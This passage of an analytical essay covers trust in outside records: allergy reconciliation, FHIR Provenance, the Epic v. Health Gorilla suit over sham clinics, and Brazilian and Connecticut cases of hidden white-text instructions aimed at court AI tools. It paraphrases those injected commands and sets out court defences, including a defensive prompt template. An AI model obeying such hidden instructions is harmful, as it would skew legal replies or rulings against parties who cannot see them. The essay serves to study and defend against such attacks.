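The doctor can easily settle the latex entry by asking the patient and adding it. The gap in the penicillin row is harder to interpret. The outside hospital may have deleted the allergy after a negative skin test, or its staff may never have asked about it. The sentence that would explain the gap is in the summary's free text. The criterion covers neither free text nor test results, so the statement that matters most to this patient bypasses the procedure.

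An AI assistant could help by finding the sentence about the skin test and placing it beside the penicillin row, marked as extracted by a model from an outside document. The doctor would then see the reason when deciding.

A second weakness appears after the doctor confirms. The criterion requires the software to show the source during the comparison, but not to keep it with the new entry. If the software drops the source, the latex allergy becomes an ordinary local entry. When the clinic sends a summary to a third hospital, the staff there see the clinic as the source. The outside hospital may also get its own statement back and take it for independent confirmation.

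The criterion also regulates only software. A certified product must be able to reconcile records, but the criterion doesn't require a clinician to open the reconciliation screen, and "user" could mean a medical assistant as well as a doctor. Each hospital has to decide who may confirm the deletion of an allergy. Clark and Wilson's rule that only authorised people may run the procedure is a sensible starting point, and adding an allergy could reasonably require less authority than removing one.

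The criterion may be revised or removed. King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* (2026) traces several proposed rules to a 2025 executive order on deregulation, which the government has used to loosen the rules on health information exchange. One of these proposals, HTI-5, would remove or revise more than half of the certification criteria. Buyers should check which rule is in force on the day they sign and write the four steps into the contract, because a vendor could otherwise drop the feature if the criterion is removed.

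### How often clinicians do it, and how well

Clinicians often don't use the outside information their hospitals receive. In a federal survey for 2023, about 70% of hospitals reported that clinicians routinely had the necessary outside information available, but only a little over 40% reported that clinicians routinely used it. The second figure is rough because hospital administrators answered for their staff. It also counts any use, including when a doctor reads an outside record without reconciling it.

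The local lists are often wrong too. In a 2005 study, Cornish and colleagues compared admission orders with thorough medication histories for 151 patients at a Canadian teaching hospital, all of whom took at least four regular medicines. They found at least one unintended difference in 53.6% of patients, and the most common was a regular medicine missing from the orders. They judged that 38.6% of the differences could cause moderate to severe discomfort or worsen the patient's condition.

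The study is old, and electronic exchange should have made a full history easier to get. It still matters for systems that trust the local chart and treat anything that contradicts it as suspect, as TwinGuard-Lite's contradiction check roughly does by rejecting whichever drug arrives later. If about half of admitted patients have an error in their orders, many outside records that contradict the chart will be right.

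Neither figure measures how often a clinician would catch a false entry in an incoming list. A test that planted false entries in practice records would probably show a difference between adding and removing entries, because accepting an extra allergy takes less thought at the time than removing one. A hospital could run the same test with medication letters.

### The source fields in FHIR Provenance

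FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the main modern standard for exchanging health data between programs. It defines a record type called Provenance, which describes where another piece of data came from. The fields that matter most for a trust level are these:

| Field | What it holds | In the penicillin case |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The data that this record describes | The clinic's updated allergy entry |
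| Recorded | When the software wrote this record | The day the doctor reconciled |
| Activity | What happened to the data | An update |
| Agent | Who took part, and in what role | The clinic's doctor as author, the outside hospital as the source of the information |
| On behalf of | The organisation an agent acted for | The clinic |
| Entity | The material used, and how | The discharge summary, as a source |
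| Signature | An optional digital signature | The outside hospital's signature, if it supplied one |

If these fields are filled in properly, an entry keeps its source after a doctor confirms it. The allergy entry would name both the doctor who endorsed it and the document it came from. Software could then apply different rules to an entry based on a local allergist's test and one that a doctor copied from a letter.

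However, the fields contain only the claims of whoever filled them in. A sham clinic can name itself as author and enter any date, so the remedy for TwinGuard-Lite's forged labels applies here too. The receiving hospital takes the sender's identity from the authenticated connection and treats the rest as the sender's claim. The signature would help, but the standard makes it optional. Provenance also has no field for whether the statement is true. FHIR stores that judgment with the allergy itself, whose status can be unconfirmed, confirmed, refuted or entered in error. In the penicillin case, marking the allergy as refuted is better than deleting it, because the next reader can see that someone once recorded it and someone else ruled it out.

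### What Epic and the hospitals allege

Epic, the nonprofit OCHIN and three health systems (Trinity Health, UMass Memorial Health and Reid Health) filed the suit on 13 January 2026 in a federal court in California. The main defendant is Health Gorilla, an implementer that competes with Epic and is one of TEFCA's designated networks. Other defendants include several companies that allegedly obtained records.

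According to the plaintiffs, Health Gorilla enabled companies to improperly access and profit from nearly 300,000 records from Epic's customers alone. Epic (2026) alleges that the companies posed as healthcare providers, requested records supposedly for treatment and then marketed them to lawyers looking for people who could join mass lawsuits. To seem genuine, they allegedly used fictitious websites, shell companies and sham National Provider Identifiers, the numbers that identify American healthcare providers. The plaintiffs also allege that the owners set up new companies when they were caught.

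TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* describes the complaint's allegations about one customer, RavillaMed, which offers care management for chronic illness. RavillaMed allegedly obtained more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 that October, and sent far fewer back. Epic regards this imbalance as a warning sign because a clinic that treats patients also produces records about them. The complaint also cites stock photographs and missing contact details on the company's website.

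The plaintiffs also allege that the defendants inserted "junk data" into patients' records to look as if they were treating them. If a network tracks how many documents a member sends back, a member with no patients has a reason to send useless ones. Counting documents without examining them is therefore a poor way to tell whether a member is giving care.

Most of the lawsuit is about secrecy, meaning records that went to people who shouldn't have had them. The junk data is an integrity problem, and the one that matters for an assistant reading the chart. The plaintiffs call the documents clinically useless and argue that they endanger patients and waste clinicians' time. They don't allege that an AI assistant acted on one. But a form from a check-up call that never took place could list "no known allergies" because that was the default. An assistant summarising the patient's outside records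 would then find that neither the hospital's document nor the sham clinic's lists a penicillin allergy, and could report that they agree. This could happen even if the person who wrote the form didn't mean to deceive anyone about allergies.

### Health Gorilla's answer

Health Gorilla (2026) categorically rejects the allegations. Its chief executive, Bob Watson, said the company suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns and began an investigation. Watson also accused Epic of using its dominance to shut out competitors.

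In February the company asked the court to dismiss the case. HIStalk's *News 2/27/26* (2026) sets out three arguments:

- Both frameworks require members to go through dispute resolution before they sue.
- The frameworks give the power of enforcement to Carequality and to TEFCA's coordinating body, and not to private parties.
- The complaint shows at most that Health Gorilla should have been more suspicious, and not that it knew of deliberate misconduct.

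The first two concern who should decide. Health API Guy's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* explains that both agreements make an exception for parties who need an immediate court order to prevent irreparable harm. Epic could argue that a continuing leak of records qualifies. The third concerns what vouching for someone entails, specifically whether an implementer is responsible for what it failed to notice.

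Some of the smaller defendants also deny wrongdoing. LlamaLab (2026), which retrieves medical records for patients and their lawyers, says that it belongs to neither network, has never sold or misused patient data, and has no connection to the other defendants. It asked the court to dismiss the claims or try them separately. Olsen (2026) reports in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* that Epic dropped its claims against another defendant, SelfRx, in June. Epic had accused SelfRx of retrieving over 100,000 records for profit, but dropped the claims after the company said that it didn't know who had taken them.

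### The GuardDog settlement and the court orders

GuardDog Telehealth, another Health Gorilla customer, settled in March 2026. In the agreed judgment, it said it had meant to provide chronic care management and remote monitoring but that this "did not happen". Its business was instead requesting and summarising medical records and giving them to law firms, and a predecessor company had done similar work from 2022 to 2024. GuardDog accepted a permanent ban from both frameworks and had to delete the records it had obtained from them, but nobody paid damages.

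GuardDog also said it believed this use was allowed and that Health Gorilla knew about it. Health Gorilla called the judgment "incomplete at best and misleading at worst" and pointed out that GuardDog never says it told Health Gorilla about any use other than treatment. Days later, the two companies jointly released a marketing case study from 2025 in which GuardDog presented its services as treatment. A co-owner of GuardDog said that the patients had signed authorisations and that the services were for treatment, which is hard to reconcile with the judgment. Health Gorilla also cites 21 recorded meetings in which GuardDog made the same claims.

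If Health Gorilla's account of those meetings is accurate, they support its claim that it didn't know. They also show that a customer's own description of its business is weak evidence, however often the customer repeats it.

The Sequoia Project, which coordinates TEFCA, lists the suit as pending in its case summary, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*. The summary includes the injunction against GuardDog and the dismissal of SelfRx, but no decision on Health Gorilla's motion.

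The most recent order came on 7 August from the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges that decides where related lawsuits should proceed. The panel sent nine proposed class actions, filed by patients over the same events, to one judge in southern Florida. It said it intended to add Epic's case, though the parties may object. The order describes Health Gorilla's conduct as having "led to all the alleged breaches", but the panel was deciding only the venue and made no finding of liability. The same order lists Health Gorilla's knowledge and its customers' purposes as questions still to be answered.

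| Question | What the parties state | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Did customers request records for treatment and use them for something else? | The plaintiffs allege it. GuardDog admitted supplying law firms, then said its services were treatment. LlamaLab denies misuse. | Nothing after a trial. GuardDog's admissions don't bind the others. |
| Did Health Gorilla know? | The plaintiffs allege that it knew or ignored clear signs. Health Gorilla denies it. | Nothing |
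| Did defendants insert junk data? | The plaintiffs allege it. Health Gorilla rejects the complaint as a whole. | Nothing |
| May GuardDog use the networks again? | GuardDog agreed to a ban. | Permanent injunction |

### Admitting members and answering for them

A hospital has to decide how far to trust the networks before the verdict. The GuardDog judgment alone shows that a company can have access for treatment purposes while mainly supplying law firms. A provider number and a website are weak evidence that a company provides care, and a check when a member joins a network can't show what that member will do a year later.

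A better check would ask the patients. Suppose the network picks $n$ of a member's requests at random and asks each patient whether that clinic treats them. If a share $p$ of the requests are sham, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $n = 30$, this comes to about 96%. Thirty phone calls are little work for 17,000 records. But some patients won't answer and others won't recognise the name of a company that a real clinic hired, so the results would justify a closer look but not automatic expulsion.

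Someone also has to be responsible for each member. The contracts name the implementer, but the parties disagree about the extent of its responsibility. If it is liable only for what it knew, it has a reason not to look closely at a paying customer. If it is liable for every customer's lie, it may turn away small clinics, and emergency departments would then lack those clinics' patient records. Liability for ignoring plain warning signs seems to me too vague a standard unless the network defines the signs beforehand, for example by setting a limit on requests without matching visits. MedCity News (2026) reports that experts see the case as more about defining common rules than stopping one bad actor.

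Hospitals that send records also carry some of this responsibility. In several of their suits, the patients name Epic and health systems as defendants, alleging that they failed to protect records from improper requests.

### Expelling a member

Expelling a company from the network wouldn't stop its owner from registering another one under a new name. The plaintiffs compare the alleged scheme to a Hydra, the monster that grew new heads. To keep expelled owners out, the network would need to record who owns and runs each member and check new applicants against that list. Even then, if SelfRx truly doesn't know who took the records, identifying the company named in a request doesn't identify the person who received the data.

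The power to expel can also be abused. Nearly half of American acute-care hospitals use Epic's software, and Epic competes with some of the companies it reports. Particle Health, another data company, is suing Epic on antitrust grounds, and the judge let its monopolisation claims proceed. In the same ruling, the judge found the corrective plan that Carequality had imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable", a phrase that an Epic spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*. A rival can report a real problem and also gain from it, which is a good reason for a neutral body to decide on expulsions.

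Speed matters more for suspension than for expulsion. Health Gorilla says it suspended the disputed connections at once and investigated afterwards. That order makes sense whoever is right about the rest, because junk documents stop arriving during the investigation and a genuine clinic gets its access back afterwards. That clinic's patients are worse off in the meantime, so the investigation needs a deadline.

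### Withdrawing documents already accepted

A ban stops new documents but doesn't remove old ones. GuardDog has to delete the records it took, though the reported terms don't cover documents sent from a sham provider into patients' charts. Each hospital that accepted such documents would have to find them itself.

FHIR Provenance makes this feasible when hospitals have filled it in. Let $D_0$ be every item whose Provenance names the expelled company as an agent. Software can then repeatedly add whatever someone derived from those items:

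$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\,x : x \text{ lists an item of } D_k \text{ as its source}\,\}$$

When a round adds nothing new, the set contains every recorded descendant, including reconciled list entries, AI-written summaries and notes that cite a summary. The hospital could then work through it in this order:

1. Hide the documents from AI assistants and searches at once, so that nothing new builds on them.
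2. Mark them as entered in error, and keep the originals. A doctor may have relied on one, and a court may want to see it. The plaintiffs in the Epic case list the cost of keeping copies of improperly transferred records among their losses.
3. Reopen each reconciled entry that drew on them and show the clinician what the list contained before.
4. Review the orders that clinicians placed in the meantime, starting with the dangerous ones.
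5. Notify every hospital that received a copy.

Step 3 needs a clinician. Suppose a doctor marked the penicillin allergy as refuted because of a document that turns out to be a sham. Restoring the old entry automatically could be wrong, because the patient may since have had a real skin test or taken amoxicillin without a reaction. The clinician has to weigh these later events, and can do so only if the software kept the earlier version of the entry.

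The search misses sentences that someone copied by hand into a progress note and chatbot answers that someone pasted in, because neither has a Provenance link to the source document. Staff can search notes for distinctive phrases from the withdrawn documents, and a language model could probably also find reworded versions. It would also flag some sentences that didn't come from those documents, since "no known allergies" appears in thousands of genuine notes, and the clinician would then have to ask the patient again.

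## Hidden instructions in court filings: Brazil and Connecticut

A judge who finds hidden text in a filing can usually punish someone for it, because lawyers have to sign what they file in court. The owner of a sham clinic, by contrast, can reappear on a health network under a new name. Brazilian courts have fined several lawyers for hidden text since May 2026, and a Connecticut judge sanctioned a litigant for it in August. Courts also have to decide how their own AI tools should treat filings, since nearly all of them come from people who want to win.

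### The ruling in Parauapebas

A machine and tractor operator in Pará, in northern Brazil, sued a farm for overtime and other unpaid wages. The worker's petition contained a sentence, in white text on a white page, instructing any artificial intelligence to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, regardless of any other instructions.

The word "contest" seems to refer to the defendant's formal reply, which Brazilian lawyers call a *contestação*. Under Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure, a court presumes facts are true if the defendant doesn't specifically dispute them, and it treats a document as authentic if the other side doesn't challenge it. So if the farm's lawyer had used an AI tool that followed the hidden instruction, the worker's evidence would have carried more weight in court without anyone checking it.

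The court used Galileu, an AI assistant that helps judges and their staff analyse filings and draft documents. The regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul (TRT-4) developed it, and the council that oversees Brazil's labour courts adopted it nationally. A TRT-4 training notice also covers using it to draft orders on whether an appeal is admissible.

AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) carries TRT-4's account of the incident. Galileu detected the hidden passage while processing the complaint, showed the user a prominent alert with the technical details, and kept the passage out of the material the model worked on. It didn't comment on the lawyers' conduct or suggest a penalty. The judge, Luis Carlos de Araujo Santos Júnior, examined the text before deciding anything. Sagin, who heads the Mato Grosso bar's AI commission, writes in the article *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the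 court changed the colour of the type to make the sentence readable.

On 12 May the judge fined the worker's two lawyers R$84,250 (about $16,000), which was 10% of the value of the claim. The law allows up to 20% for conduct that offends the dignity of justice. The judge considered how serious the conduct was, the need to deter others, and the lack of actual harm. The farm had never filed a reply, so no AI tool could have weakened one. The judge ruled that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the document, whether or not the instruction worked.

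The most disputed part of the ruling is the fine on the lawyers. The Code normally prohibits judges from imposing this kind of fine on lawyers and leaves discipline to the bar. The judge reasoned that this protection exists so that lawyers can defend their clients freely, and that sabotaging the court's work does not count as defending a client. The client, who had no part in drafting the complaint, paid nothing. Some Brazilian scholars object that judges could use the same reasoning to punish lawyers they merely find troublesome.

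The Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days. In a joint statement quoted in O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they denied trying to manipulate the judge and said they would appeal. They said they had wanted to protect their client from AI and had aimed the text at the other side's reply. The text's wording supports their claim about its target. But the farm was entitled to a proper reply, and the court relies on each side to test the other's evidence. One of the lawyers also said she had no access to the case file before the judgment, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*.

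### Later cases and the effect of fines

In July, the regional labour court of Bahia sanctioned a lawyer in Salvador after Galileu detected another hidden instruction. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System*, a short AI-generated summary, mentions fines and a further investigation but gives no amounts. In June, an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 in a similar case (PB Agora, *Caso inédito*, 2026).

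By September, cases had reached Brazil's highest courts. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) lists several of them. The article promotes a company's tool for detecting hidden text, so it may overstate the problem, but other newspapers also reported the two Supreme Court cases.

| Court | What the hidden text asked for | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas | A superficial reply to the complaint | 10% of the claim, paid by two lawyers |
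| Labour court, São Paulo | A judgment dismissing the claim | Ten monthly minimum wages, paid by two lawyers |
| Superior Court of Justice, Sixth Panel | A reading in favour of the defence | Referral to the bar and prosecutors |
| Superior Court of Justice, Second Panel | Wording not given | 10% of the value of the case, paid by a municipality |
| Supreme Court, Justice Zanin | A successful appeal | Two monthly minimum wages |
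| Supreme Court, Justice Moraes | Denial of "all GPT commands" | R$5,000, paid by a lawyer |

The sanctions vary widely, as does who pays them. In the Second Panel's case, the client paid, although its lawyer had signed the appeal.

Whether a fine deters someone depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the amount. Let $p$ be the chance that the court detects the text, $F$ the penalty, $q$ the chance that an undetected instruction changes the outcome, and $G$ what the filer would gain from that. Someone who weighs these coolly will be deterred if

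$$p\,F > (1-p)\,q\,G$$

Suppose the penalty is 10% of the claim and the gain is the whole claim. If courts detect half of all attempts, the fine deters as long as an undetected instruction works less than 10% of the time. If they detect only one in ten, that limit falls to about 1.1%. The actual limits are probably higher, since a lawyer also risks suspension and rarely stands to gain the full amount. Where a client faces prison, though, a fine of R$5,000 is small compared with the possible benefit of a successful instruction. The lawyer in the Moraes case represented a defendant accused over the riots of 8 January 2023 in Brasília (Maia, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*).

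Not everyone makes such calculations. Macia (2026) reports in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* that the lawyer in the Zanin case admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish". The new cases after May might suggest that the Parauapebas fine deterred few people, but courts were also looking harder by then, so we can't tell from the number of cases.

A lawyer can also be fined for a hidden command they didn't plant, such as one in a template copied from the internet or in a draft reused from someone else. Estado de Minas reports that the higher courts haven't accepted ignorance as an excuse, so lawyers have good reason to check their own files. Sagin suggests pasting all of a document's text into a plain text editor, which takes about five seconds and shows most white or tiny type, but not commands in the file's metadata.

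A court also cannot fine a stranger who hides text in an online study that a party later files in good faith, so technical protection has to cover such cases.

### What Resolution 615 and Proseg-IA ask of courts

The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises Brazil's courts, regulates their use of AI through Resolution 615/2025, in force since July 2025. Article 19 allows AI tools only as support. A judge must review their output and remains fully responsible for the decision. Article 32 requires systems to let court users review the output and the data behind it.

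Four weeks after the Parauapebas ruling, the council approved CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), which deals specifically with hidden instructions. It backs Proseg-IA, a programme to protect court AI systems against manipulation. Proseg-IA is not yet binding; the note makes recommendations and leaves formal rules for later.

Its central recommendation is to treat everything in a case file as untrusted data, including attachments, metadata and text that software has recognised in scanned images. This applies to both parties equally. A court system would handle a filing roughly like this:

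1. Software extracts the text along with its font size, colour, contrast, position and page.
2. It separates text that a person would normally see from suspect material, such as white type, hidden layers or text outside the page.
3. The model receives the visible text, marked as data and not as instructions.
4. The system keeps the suspect material, records why it set it aside, and lets a person examine it.
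5. The model answers in a fixed format that suits the task, with references to the pages it relied on.
6. If the system finds a hidden instruction, the court records this in the case file.

Software can apply Step 2 without judging what a sentence means. That is useful in law, where genuine documents are full of commands such as "summon the defendant". A ruling on a hidden instruction may also quote it, as the Parauapebas judgment does. A filter that looked for commands to an AI might delete the quotation, but one based on visibility would keep it.

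The format in step 5 also limits what a hidden instruction can achieve. A tool meant for summaries shouldn't be able to produce phrases like "I convict" or "I grant the request", so the CNJ suggests blocking them or sending them to a person for review. But it concedes that such filters are "necessary but not sufficient", since a hidden instruction can shape a summary that still looks impartial.

Separating visible from hidden text may be hard when documents are stored as plain text, which has no colour or position. Codex, the CNJ's national repository, held 3.6 billion court documents in 2023, all converted to plain text, according to Sagin. An assistant reading from such a store can't tell whether a person could have seen a given sentence, unless the software sorted the text before conversion or goes back to the original file. The CNJ proposes a separate system that prepares documents before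 any AI tool reads them and preserves colour and position.

The recommendations come in three levels. The first covers basic records, logs, human supervision and simple checks on output. The second adds the separation of suspect text, and the third adds adversarial testing. The CNJ fears that demanding everything at once would strain budgets and lead courts to comply only on paper. That concern is reasonable, but a court that met only the first level could still pass hidden text straight to its model. It would then depend on human review, which the CNJ expects to become a formality in busy courts if reviewers can't see sources and warnings.

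### The Minas Gerais template

A week before the Parauapebas ruling, the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts (CIJMG) issued guidance titled *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). It advises judges to give AI tools narrow tasks, such as extracting information, and never to let them weigh evidence. It also advises judges to ask the party whether the filing contains a hidden prompt before fining anyone for an offence against the dignity of justice.

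The centre also offers a defensive prompt for judges to paste into their AI tool. It forbids the model to obey commands that the parties have placed in the file. If the model finds one, it must name the party and lawyer, quote the text, and draft a section imposing the maximum fine and referring the matter to the bar and prosecutors.

The template contradicts the rest of the guidance. A model that drafts a conviction is judging a party's conduct before anyone has asked the party for an explanation. It also can't determine who wrote the hidden text. Suppose a company files a contract that the other side drafted, and the contract contains a line in white type. The model would draft a fine against the company, which is the wrong party. The judge could correct the error, but a finished draft makes that less likely.

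A defensive prompt is also weak protection, because the model receives it as text alongside the attack. Galileu's approach in Parauapebas was better because its software kept the passage from the model, reported it, and left the judge to decide what to do.

In July the state court of Acre adopted the Minas Gerais guidance, together with a federal court's security protocol against prompt injection (Tribunal de Justiça do Acre's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026)). The Minas Gerais centre also recommends filters that remove hidden text, while the CNJ wants courts to set that text aside and keep it. Keeping it is safer, since a judge can't fairly punish someone over text that the court has deleted.

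### Why detection isn't enough

Courts caught all the known cases, so these cases don't show how many hidden instructions went unnoticed. TRT-4's account gives no detection rate for Galileu. Sagin doubts that most Brazilian courts filter hidden text at all, because the public documentation mainly describes human review, logs and training.

A court could estimate the miss rate by planting test files, as the CNJ recommends. If the software catches all $n$ of them, the true miss rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

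$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 files this is about 9.5%. The test also covers only tricks its designers thought of, and the CNJ warns that testing too briefly can create a false sense of security.

In CONPEDI's conference volume *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), Newton Pereira Ramos Neto, Wendelson Pereira Pessoa and Dennys Damião Rodrigues Albino argue more broadly that Brazilian law handles hidden instructions badly whether or not the court detects them. When a court detects one, the judge has to stretch general rules on good faith to punish it, as in Parauapebas. When an undetected instruction works, they consider this proof that the court accepted the AI's output uncritically, in breach of Resolution 615. They regard this as the more serious problem because the court is then at fault.

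The argument is right about where the greater danger lies, but a hidden instruction can succeed even when someone has honestly reviewed the output. If the instruction makes a summary leave out one of the defendant's five arguments, checking the citations won't reveal the gap, just as it won't reveal an allergy missing from a chart summary. This strengthens the case for keeping hidden text away from the model.

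They also point out that Brazil has no national procedure for what happens after someone finds hidden text. They say courts need rules on how to reveal the text, who examines it, how to preserve the evidence, and how the parties can dispute the technical findings. The CNJ's note fills part of this gap by listing what to keep, including the original document, a hash of the relevant passages, the versions of the model and its instructions, and the logs. But it gives the parties no way to contest a finding, and it leaves sanctions to each judge.

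### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In October 2025, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued a company in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. After a clerk denied one of his requests, he filed a motion for a default judgment that contained hidden instructions in white three-point type for any AI model to agree with the filing and help reverse the clerk's decision.

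Judge Walter Spader Jr. spotted the hidden text when he noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. He then denied the motion, and he states that Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings. He was partly lucky that the text took up room on the page, since a command squeezed into a header, as in the Moraes case, might leave no gap.

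Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing. Elliott then filed more hidden messages, including a greeting and a link to a comic video. On 6 August, Spader sanctioned him. Bush and Gray believe this is the first American decision of its kind. Berman (2026) quotes the decision at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*.

Spader starts from the purpose of a filing, which is to address the court and the other party at once. Its integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Hidden text breaks this premise and resembles an *ex parte* communication, a private approach to the judge that the other side can't hear or answer. Elliott could have commented on anyone's use of AI in visible words, and Spader took the concealment as evidence of bad intent.

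The comparison isn't exact, because an *ex parte* message reaches the judge, whereas this one reached nobody, and the judge would have been its victim rather than a willing listener. But the reason for the ban still applies, because the other party gets no chance to reply. Spader also held that "the wrong lies in the attempt", so it didn't matter that no AI read the filing. The Parauapebas judge had reached the same conclusion, and Spader, who found no American precedent, cited that ruling (Mondaq). He had used Google's Gemini to translate it.

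Connecticut already requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing to verify the output. Spader points out that this rule protects courts from unreliable output, such as invented precedents, and "does not, by its nature, reach a filer who manipulates the input". A lawyer could check every citation in a brief and still hide a command in it. He therefore relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent power over its own proceedings.

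Elliott described his text as an audit. He said that some of the court's orders had consisted of the single word "DENIED" and that he wanted to find out whether anyone was reading his filings. He told 404 Media that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever find the text, and if it did, the result would show that a machine had processed the document (404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). Spader didn't believe him. The wording also counts against his explanation, because Elliott asked for a result in his favour, and a favourable ruling wouldn't have shown whether an AI or a judge had been persuaded. An auditor could have asked the AI to add a harmless code word to its answer instead.

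404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was a single informal test, and a model's account of what influenced it isn't reliable evidence.

As a sanction, Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott must now bring his filings to the courthouse on paper, but his case continues, and he may still use AI to prepare them. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. Filing on paper takes Elliott some time but little money, so the sanction suits a litigant without a lawyer better than a fine of 10% of the claim would.

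It also filters out white type, which disappears when printed. Elliott objects that light-grey text could survive printing and reappear when a clerk scans the page. That is possible, but a careful reader would have some chance of seeing text dark enough for the scanner to pick up.

### How a document gains standing in court

A court doesn't believe a document just because someone has filed it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, whoever offers an item in an American federal court must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is what they claim it is. Connecticut has a similar rule. The bar is fairly low, and a witness who recognises a letter may be enough. Rule 902 accepts some items without a witness, such as certified public records or data that a qualified person has certified by comparing hashes.

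Suppose the patient from the clinic takes amoxicillin, has a severe reaction and sues. The clinic offers the outside hospital's discharge summary in its defence. The hospital's records office can certify that the summary is a genuine copy of its record, but, like a digital signature, the certification doesn't show that the skin test took place. The clinic also has to satisfy the hearsay rule, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements as proof of what they assert. Ordinary business records usually qualify for an exception, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. The patient's lawyer can then question the allergist or argue that the hospital mixed up two patients.

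A judge may also admit a document for one purpose only. The clinic might offer the summary just to show what its doctor had read before placing the order. For that purpose it doesn't matter whether the test took place.

| Stage | What it settles | What an assistant could properly write |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic files the summary | Who submitted it | "The clinic has filed a summary that reports a negative skin test." |
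| Authentication | The hospital produced it | "The hospital's summary reports a negative skin test." |
| Admission | The judge or jury may consider it, perhaps for one purpose | "The clinic relies on the summary to show that the test took place. The patient disputes this." |
| Finding | The court's answer to the disputed question | "The court found that the test took place." |

In terms of trust levels, authentication establishes provenance, and a finding of fact is closer to endorsement. But a court endorses a statement only after the other side has had a chance to challenge it, and the finding generally binds only the parties to that case. A hospital's reconciliation has no opposing party.

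An AI assistant can easily skip these stages. It receives the complaint, the reply and the exhibits together, and may write "the patient had a negative skin test" when only the clinic's lawyer has said so. One of the CNJ's suggested summary fields, "main facts", could encourage this. A safer format would label every statement with a party and a stage. The software can take both from the court's docket, so it wouldn't need to rely on the model's reading of the file.

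If the judge later excludes the summary, a draft the assistant has already written may still depend on it without mentioning it. Asking the assistant to disregard the summary would be unreliable, but the court can remove it from the material and generate the draft again. To do this, the court needs a list of the documents used for each draft.

The parties also can't answer a summary they never see. Nobody expects judges to share the private memos they have always received from their clerks, but a clerk wouldn't follow an order in white type. As a reasonable compromise, courts could disclose which AI tool reads the files and at what stage, without publishing each summary. Ramos Neto and his co-authors note that parties in Brazil usually don't know even this.

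### What a court owes the parties when a filter removes text

Software may set aside text that nobody meant to hide, such as the searchable layer of a scanned exhibit. To avoid this, it can compare the words stored in the file with the words on an image of the page. If $T_{\text{file}}$ is the set of passages stored in the file and $T_{\text{page}}$ the set that character recognition finds on the image, the suspect passages are

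$$S = T_{\text{file}} \setminus T_{\text{page}}$$

A normal searchable text layer matches the image and passes. Recognition errors would still leave fragments of text in $S$, and a pale footnote might end up there too. If that footnote cited the key precedent, the assistant's summary would omit that precedent even though the lawyer had done nothing wrong.

The parties therefore need to know when the court's software has withheld part of a filing. The CNJ recommends adding a clear, factual certificate to the case file. It could state which document contained the withheld text, what kind of text it was, what the software did with it and when, and which versions of the model and instructions were running. The president of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has gone further and ordered staff to certify attempts to insert hidden instructions. The certificate shouldn't accuse anyone, since the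 software can't determine who wrote the text or why.

The filer should then have a chance to respond before any sanction. Spader's order gave Elliott that chance, and the Minas Gerais centre's advice to ask the party first would do the same more simply. Asking could also reveal who wrote the text, which would matter where one of two lawyers says she never saw the file. If the passage is harmless, the court should restore it and run the summary again.

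Sagin advises lawyers who find a suspicious passage in an opponent's filing to preserve the file without converting it and ask the court for an expert examination.

If the hidden text reached the model before anyone noticed, the court also has to replace every summary and draft that drew on the file, as it would for an excluded exhibit. If a judge had already relied on one of those summaries or drafts, the court should tell the parties.

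The notice has to go to both sides because the other party's lawyer has probably received the same file. That lawyer may have given it to an assistant with weaker protection than the court's, as the flaw in Vincent AI showed. If Galileu had alerted only the judge, and the farm in Parauapebas had hired a lawyer who used AI, that lawyer could have filed a reply weakened by the hidden instructions without learning why it was weak.
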